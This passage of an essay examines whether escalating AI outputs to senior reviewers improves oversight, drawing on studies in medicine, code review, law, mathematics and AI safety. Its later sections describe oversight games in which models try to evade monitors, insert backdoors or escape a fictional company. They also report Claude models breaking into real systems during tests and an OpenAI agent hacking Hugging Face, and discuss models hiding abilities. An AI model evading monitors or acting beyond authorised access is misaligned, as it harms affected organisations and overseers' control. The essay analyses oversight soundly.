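Six readers are too few to settle any of this, since one unusually good radiologist could account for a whole level's result. The answer key was also based on radiologists' grading rather than biopsies. For the images from private hospital collections, two mid-level radiologists assigned the grades and a senior one settled their disagreements, so senior readers may have scored well partly because they shared the habits of the people who wrote the key. The scores also don't measure how often readers at each level rejected the AI system's wrong suggestions, which is the skill that escalation depends on.

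AI help can also narrow the gap between novices and experienced people by making the experienced ones perform worse. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novice programmers solved more debugging tasks with a language model than without one, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. Overall, the group without AI solved more tasks correctly and got fewer wrong. Models have improved since then, so this result may not hold for current ones.

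### Senior and junior developers

Software companies should be able to compare senior and junior reviewers more easily than hospitals can, because they already record who reviewed each change and can often find out whether the change worked. Several recent studies nearly make this comparison.

In the largest experiment, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*) had 447 Microsoft engineers, ranging from new-graduate level to principal engineer and above, review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the code's label called the author a junior or a principal engineer, and whether it said the author had used AI.

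The AI label made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves. But they rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior had written it. This effect was fairly small and did not detectably differ between senior and junior reviewers.

Butler and colleagues found that reviewers of every rank judge code partly by its author's rank. They analysed the ratings and the number of comments, but not which of the planted bugs each reviewer found, so the study doesn't show whether senior reviewers find more bugs. The bias towards senior authors matters more as AI systems write more of the code. If a junior and a principal engineer submit the same AI-written change, the principal engineer's version will probably get a kinder review, although neither of them wrote it. A company can avoid this by hiding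 the submitter's title.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 14 professional developers work with an AI coding assistant on tasks that had unstated security risks. None mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, even though the researchers had just interviewed them about security. Only two noticed a security problem that the task didn't point out.

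One of the two, who had two years' experience, saw that the AI-written code for updating a user's profile accepted whatever identity the request supplied without checking it, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other, who had three years' experience, asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer mentioned a kind of attack that he admitted he hadn't thought of.

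The more experienced developers had described security flaws more precisely in interviews but were no more reliable at noticing them in the code. Bappy and colleagues think that knowledge of security and a habit of asking about it mattered more than years of work. The study had only two successes and no participants with more than five years' experience, so it can't show that seniority makes no difference. It does show that people can know about a type of error and still not look for it.

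Two other studies measured reviewers' attention and preferences rather than error detection. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at code with the AI label for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex pieces, but their eye movements gave no sign that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score who found them. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) examined which of several good AI-written patches people preferred. Most of its participants were master's students, and only 14 were professionals.

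Companies could use their own records to get a first answer on whether senior reviewers check AI outputs better. At the firm that told its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes more often than others. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-written change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, rather than spending more time repairing bad code. Another company could make the same comparison between changes approved by senior and junior reviewers, if it assigned the reviewers at random.

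### What an expert can add

An expert can recognise that a claim is wrong because she knows the subject. The best evidence that this still matters for AI outputs comes from a study of scientific peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all published in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and the rest from three AI models. About half of the scientists were faculty members and nine were PhD students.

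They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
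| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers raised more important points than the best human reviewers but also made more mistakes. Many mistakes came from not knowing a subfield's customs, such as which methods its researchers accept as standard. Others came from losing track of material across a long paper and its supplements, or from exaggerating minor faults. A scientist from a neighbouring field could probably find a passage that the AI model had overlooked, but she would have more trouble recognising when it confidently objected to a method for reasons that nobody in the field would raise.

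But the only standard for whether a criticism was correct was the scientists' own judgment, and they often differed about which criticisms were wrong. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. Since both accepted most criticisms, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance alone. If they rejected about equally many, when one called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, which allows for the rarity of rejections and makes the agreement look almost perfect. A professor who overrules a PhD student's view of an AI-written criticism may therefore be correcting a mistake, or may just have a different opinion.

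Experts also need to know where AI systems tend to go wrong, which subject expertise doesn't guarantee. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested an AI system that answers questions about scientific papers. They checked its answers carefully against the papers, and one noticed that it had missed that two states were mutually exclusive. But only one of the ten set out to check whether the citations were correct, and the others found false ones by accident, if at all. The researchers running the study suggest this was because the experts had little time and were not used to a system that invents references, which a human colleague who understands a paper well enough to summarise it rarely does.

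A junior reviewer who has spent a year checking AI outputs might look at the citations first, while a senior colleague who knows far more about the subject might never think to check them. An organisation may catch more errors such as faulty citations by giving reviewers a list of common AI faults than by escalating to a more senior reviewer.

The third advantage of expertise is knowing how to test a claim. An engineer can run AI-written code with an input likely to break it, and a doctor who doubts a summary can order a test that would settle the matter. Non-experts can look things up too, but they may not know what to look for.

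### Research that makes a wrong answer more convincing

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people without that knowledge check an AI system's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). Specialists had verified the correct answers. For each question, participants estimated which answer was right, then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

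GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the participants' final answers were correct 74% of the time. On average, they would have done as well by accepting every answer without research. Half of them had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, and this group scored 73%.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. But many participants took finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. One wrote of a wrong answer that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

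Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. It is especially dangerous with fluent AI answers because most of the details in a wrong answer may be true. Suppose an AI-drafted summary correctly describes a patient's age, medicines and blood pressure but wrongly describes a mole as harmless. A reviewer who confirms those three facts may feel she has checked the summary, although none of them shows whether the mole is harmless.

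Specialists judged that when GPT-4's answer was wrong, only 39% of the research questions it suggested would have pointed a non-expert in the right direction. An expert could have told which ones those were, and Recchia and colleagues accept that the bias may be weaker in experts. Participants with some legal or medical experience did no better overall, but the analysis didn't test whether lawyers did better on the legal questions. Even the specialists in Elmore's experiment with skin biopsies moved towards a diagnosis they had seen, whatever their years of experience.

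The same researchers re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On the factual questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong (an average of 4.5, versus 5.6). This suggests that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't.

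Reviewers who override a model only when they know the answer themselves can raise accuracy without any skill at judging the model. If a model is right 75% of the time and a person knows the answers to a fifth of the questions it gets wrong, the pair will be right 80% of the time. The gain disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can answer. An expert will keep the gain for longer than a beginner because she can answer more of the questions the model gets wrong.

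### Four minutes a case

Expertise may not help reviewers who have too little time to use it. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can rule for the suing company without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. Court staff are supposed to check first that the company has met the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that attorneys at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend an average of four minutes per case verifying more than a dozen requirements.

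The researchers trained 66 law students to do this work and gave them up to ten minutes a case. They randomly assigned some students an AI assistant, which marked whether each requirement was met and quoted the relevant passages from the file. The answer key was the majority view of three trained annotators.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average at judging requirements and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted one that students without it avoided. The quotations probably helped, since a student could look up the date of a last payment instead of trusting the assistant. Accuracy improved most on requirements like this, where the reviewer has to find a specific fact in a long file.

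The students also raised many false alarms. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment.

| Reviewer | Serious defects caught (of 11) | Sound cases wrongly rejected (of 193) |
|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 8 | About 35 |
| Students with AI | 9 | About 17 |
| Someone who approves every case | 0 | 0 |

Approving everything would have produced fewer errors than either group made. But a wrongful judgment can let a company take part of someone's wages, while a wrongful rejection mostly just delays the company, so the students' errors may still be preferable.

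The court approved nearly every request. In a random sample of 92, it had rejected none for the defects the researchers looked for, although the researchers found serious defects in six. The attorneys had far more experience with these cases than the students, but they had less than half the time and no standard checklist like the one the students used. This wasn't a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show that students are better reviewers. But it does give a court that wants to catch more defects reason to try a checklist and a few more minutes of review before sending cases to someone more senior.

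### Papers whose authors may not understand them

Even the best experts find work harder to check when the person who submits it can't vouch for it. For example, a mathematics conference might receive papers on important problems from people who used an AI system to write the proofs and don't fully understand them.

An author who has worked through a proof has checked it before conference reviewers see it. If an AI system wrote the proof and the author can't follow it, the reviewers may be the first people to check it properly, and they can't count on the author to explain a difficult step.

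The conference could limit how many papers each person submits and require an author of each paper to record a video explaining the work. The limit would give reviewers more time for each paper only if the number of authors didn't grow.

The video would test whether the author understands the paper, not whether the proof is right. An author might explain the main idea clearly but miss a gap in a technical step that the AI system wrote, and another might explain a correct proof badly. If authors can supply a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line, reviewers no longer have to look for gaps. They can spend their time checking whether the theorem the computer checked is the one the paper describes, and judging whether it matters.

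## Layered oversight of AI that may surpass its reviewers

Escalation assumes that a more senior reviewer can judge the case, but for some AI outputs there may no longer be anyone who can. A computer may still be able to check an AI-written proof that conference reviewers can't follow, but most AI outputs can't be checked this way.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, has already run into this problem. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, but the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on general trends and on information from Anthropic.

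Reviewers can start doing harm well before an AI system becomes better than they are. If a system gets 1% of its outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors produces a net gain only if they object to fewer than about 0.6% of the sound outputs.

A reviewer doesn't always have to be as capable as the AI system. A biopsy can show that the system was wrong about a mole even if no doctor could have seen the mistake. Checking is hardest when no such test exists or when it would come too late, as when someone has to decide whether a model is hiding what it can do.

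### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable AI systems. In one of these methods, nested oversight, people use a weak AI model they trust to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If this succeeds, they trust the stronger model as well and use it to oversee an even stronger one. The less capable model does the checking at every step, whereas an ordinary hierarchy is supposed to have the better judge check the worse one.

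Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to evade it, and they rate the players with Elo ratings, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the evader's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((*H*−*G*)/400))

With equal ratings, this is 50%. An overseer who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

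Each AI model has one rating as an overseer and another as an evader. The researchers compared both with the model's general ability, as measured on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected small gains in ability to leave a model's rating unchanged if it was too weak to play the game. Above that level, they expected the rating to rise steadily with ability until the model had mastered the game. The ratings roughly followed this pattern in a simple game where players take turns adding to a total and try to reach 21 first.

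The researchers then tested four games that are closer to real oversight. The table shows their estimates for a target model 400 points more capable than the model people trust at the start.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify and vote out a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
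| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden harmful behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games. In all four games, the estimated results get worse as the target model gets stronger.

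These estimates already assume the best number of steps. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the overseer and the evader are closer in ability, but the chain works only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five steps succeeds 59% of the time and a chain of ten succeeds 35% of the time.

The paper's formula shows how these two effects compete. Suppose the target model is again 400 points more capable than the trusted one, an overseer would beat an equally capable evader in ten games out of eleven, and general ability helps overseers and evaders equally.

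| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all of them succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are best here, and ten are much worse than one. If overseers and evaders of equal capability were equally likely to win, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in that case. So extra steps help only in games that already favour the overseer.

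In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from extra ability than evaders do, so the best number of oversight steps grows with the gap in ability between the AI and its overseer. In Backdoor Code, evaders gain more. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but they weren't better at hiding them from the overseer.

The formula treats the steps as independent. If both steps always succeeded or failed together, the two-step chain would succeed 76% of the time rather than 58%.

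A bigger assumption is that beating a model in a game makes it trustworthy. An overseer who finds a backdoor knows the model is dangerous, but someone still has to turn that model into a reliable overseer for the next step. The researchers also told the models to misbehave, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. Since the models date from 2025 or earlier, the percentages are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The more lasting result is the method, which lets a developer estimate whether another tier would help.

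The risk of failure adds up if developers have to build a new chain of oversight for each generation of models. With a 90% chance of success each time, they would probably have failed at least once by the seventh generation.

### Tiers of AI agents in medicine

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a more familiar kind of hierarchy, in which AI agents play junior and senior medical staff. One agent decides what expertise a case needs, and another assigns each expert to one of three tiers, with up to three agents at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Each agent rates the risk, gives its confidence and recommends for or against escalation. The tier above can refuse the case. The second tier refused 15% of escalations from the first, and the third refused 30% from the second. A final agent, told that higher tiers often have more context and expertise,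 reads all the opinions and decides.

To test which tier matters most, the researchers removed the agents one tier at a time. The safety score fell most when they removed the three agents at the bottom, and least when they removed the one at the top. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the top agent was senior only because its prompt described it as an expert.

The comparison may overstate the bottom tier's importance, because that tier lost three agents and the top tier lost only one. The top agent also sees only the cases that the others escalate.

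Another experiment is more useful to an organisation that can afford only a few strong models. The researchers put the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above them, then reversed the order. The system did nearly as well with the strongest models in the first tier as with strong models in every tier, and over 2% better than with less favourable arrangements. This makes sense if a strong first-line reviewer can either settle a case or recognise that it needs to be escalated.

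The researchers measured the effect of removing tiers with MedSafetyBench, a set of unethical or unsafe medical requests, and had two AI models grade the answers. (The paper describes lower scores as safer but treats higher ones as better, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.) The score reflects how well the whole system handles bad requests, not how often a higher tier corrects a mistake or makes a sound decision worse. With OpenAI's o3 model, a single agent that acted out all three tiers scored 4.98, slightly higher than the full system's 4.89. None of the paper's five benchmarks measures what happened to real patients.

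The paper also includes a small study in which six doctors each made decisions in 20 triage scenarios, choosing how to treat patients or whom to treat first. They then looked at the AI system's reasoning and gave feedback. The system got eight scenarios right (40%) without the feedback and 12 (60%) with it, and the feedback never made a correct answer wrong. The doctors averaged 51.8% on their own.

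This result is only suggestive because it comes from 20 scenarios. If each of the four changes had been equally likely to help or harm, all four would still have helped one time in 16. On the paper's larger triage benchmark, the system scored between 58% and 62% without doctors, depending on the model. The feedback may therefore have mostly made up for an unlucky or difficult set of scenarios. That benchmark counts an answer as correct if it fits a specified value, such as fairness or risk aversion, so someone who preferred a different value could reasonably choose another answer.

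The doctors agreed moderately well about when the system needed a human reviewer. They agreed much less about whether its recommendations were appropriate, and not at all about how confident they were that it had dealt with the main risks. If the system passed such a case to one of these doctors, the answer might depend heavily on which doctor reviewed it.

### Adding ability to a reviewer

An organisation can make the task easier for the reviewers it has instead of looking for a more senior one. One way is decomposition, or splitting a task that nobody can judge as a whole into parts that somebody can. Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed one such method, iterated amplification, in 2018.

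Suppose an AI system writes a long treatment guideline. One reviewer could check each dose, another could check whether the cited trials exist, and a third could repeat the calculations. This lets people with ordinary skills check most of a document that none of them could have written. But if the guideline has 50 parts and each check is 99% reliable, there is about a 61% chance that all 50 checks are right. The guideline can also be wrong even if every part is right, for example if it combines two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together. Someone has to be responsible for checking the whole guideline, since the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied did worse when no agent had that duty.

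Another way to add ability to the review is debate, which gives the reviewer a capable critic. In the version that Engels and colleagues tested, two AI models defended opposite answers over three rounds, and a third model read the arguments and chose between them. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an answer can still recognise it once an opponent points it out. Encouragingly, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But on another set, more capable judges barely did better.

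The judges in these experiments could not read the original source, which made their task harder. At the clinic, an AI critic might tell the junior doctor that last year's photograph contradicts the draft. She could look at the photograph and learn something from it, whoever won the argument. The method would fail if the two debaters worked together to deceive her, or if the wrong answer were easier to defend.

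Reviewers can also use tools that search more material than they could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. A partner's faulty set-up had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that staff came across only while collecting files to share with METR.

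Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The scan escalated 9.2 million of them to Claude, which read them in more detail. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious. A person reading one transcript per minute would need about 77 years of full-time work to read those 9.2 million.

No senior reviewer could replace this tool, however good their judgment, but it still has the usual weaknesses of a tiered review. Claude never read the 98% of transcripts that the first scan passed over, and it may share blind spots with the other Claude models whose behaviour it was reviewing. The scan found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small number and staff already knew what those cases looked like.

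### A proof that nobody senior had to approve

Mathematics has a kind of check that doesn't depend on the reviewer's rank and depends little on their ability. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a certain kind of formula with yes-or-no inputs always depends noticeably on at least one input, however many it has. If they were right, then for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, quantum computers wouldn't need vastly fewer look-ups than ordinary computers.

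In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, found with its own research system and an unreleased Anthropic model. The proof came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it, both because of the certificate and because other experts had gone through it. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), who were among those experts, explained the proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, with help from Anthropic's public models.

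Anyone who wanted to escalate this proof would probably have sent it to Aaronson, whose name is on the conjecture. But he wrote that he was no longer an expert on it, and the proof could be checked without him in Lean, which applies the same rules whoever submits a proof. Human attempts had been less reliable. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about one that turned out to be wrong.

Lean can also check work that is too long for anyone to read. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish, and would probably miss mistakes.

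A proof can therefore be certified long before anyone understands it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, hardly any of which had yet been understood by a human. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for years. She told him that it read like something by "someone who's on psychedelics", but Lean had certified it. Only some of the 372 results had certificates, so checking the others still required people who could follow them.

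As with the conference papers, people still have to check that the certified theorem is the intended one and work out what it means. After the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. Aaronson had the expertise to correct this mistake, which Lean could not do. He replied that the proof rules out only one kind of advantage, which he had never expected to exist.

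Most AI outputs can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how to express "this mole is harmless" or "this model has no hidden goals" as a statement that a program could prove. It may work for some parts of a larger task. For example, a clinic could get a proof that its software never recommends more than the maximum dose in a table, but a doctor would still have to judge whether the table is right for a particular patient.

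### METR as an outside tier

Judging whether a model is safe enough to use is very different from checking a formal proof. Anthropic publishes its own assessment, and outside reviewers then check its reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The report acknowledges that models might hide more ability, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

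METR then reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They considered the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

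This kind of agreement may not last. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, the conclusion has to be revisited whenever they improve. METR had already found in June that its hardest tasks couldn't put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 can do, so evidence that the models can't do enough damage is becoming harder to collect.

The reviewers also had a limited view of that evidence because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They could find gaps in the argument but were unlikely to notice a fact that the report had left out. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

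For a second review in November, Anthropic gave METR much more private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. The extra access revealed one difference, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher.

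Better access to evidence helped METR but not the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. Other experts can't repeat its analysis, so they have to decide how far to trust its judgment. METR itself was unsure, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

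Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. He points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR shares a building with some of them. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it gives METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

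Gyges is right about authority, but his argument is weaker as a criticism of METR's judgment. Social ties can bias a reviewer without anyone noticing, yet METR published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. METR also seems to have some influence without formal power. After reviewing an earlier report in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines its review had anticipated. Anthropic also found the missed transcripts, with the fourth break-in, because it was preparing files for METR, and it might not have looked again if no outside reviewer had been waiting for them.

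### Why a senior person might still sign

If nobody in an organisation can tell whether an output is right, a senior reviewer's approval doesn't make it more likely to be right. There are still reasons to require that approval, but they have more to do with the reviewer's authority than with their ability to judge the output.

Some decisions depend on values as well as facts. The triage benchmark tested whether AI agents followed a value they were given, such as fairness, but at a real hospital someone has to choose that value. Even if an AI system could predict better than any doctor how many patients would survive under each policy, that wouldn't be enough reason to let it choose between saving the most lives and giving everyone an equal chance. Senior people aren't necessarily fairer than junior ones, but a hospital's director has a recognised right to decide for the hospital, and patients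 and the public can hold her to account for how she uses it.

Accountability also gives the person who signs a reason to ask for better evidence. A director who expects to be held responsible for an accident may insist on an outside review or a longer trial, even if she couldn't do either herself. This works only if she can refuse to sign and sometimes does. If she has neither the time nor the power to refuse, her signature mainly determines who gets blamed.

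The best reason to keep a senior person in the process is that someone must be able to stop it, which requires much less knowledge than judging the output. Suppose a month's delay to a new model costs its developer $10 million and a serious accident would cost $50 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a 0.02% chance of the accident. An executive can make that decision if she knows how strong the evidence of safety is, which she can learn from a review like METR's. She doesn't need to be cleverer than the model or prove that it's dangerous.

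A junior reviewer usually can't halt a valuable project, however good her reasons. A company could let any reviewer pause a system but require a senior person to restart it. A junior reviewer could then act on her doubts at once, and someone with authority would decide how much delay to accept.

Companies sometimes use this power. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It decided this only after an AI agent it was testing had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and surprised OpenAI's own officials.
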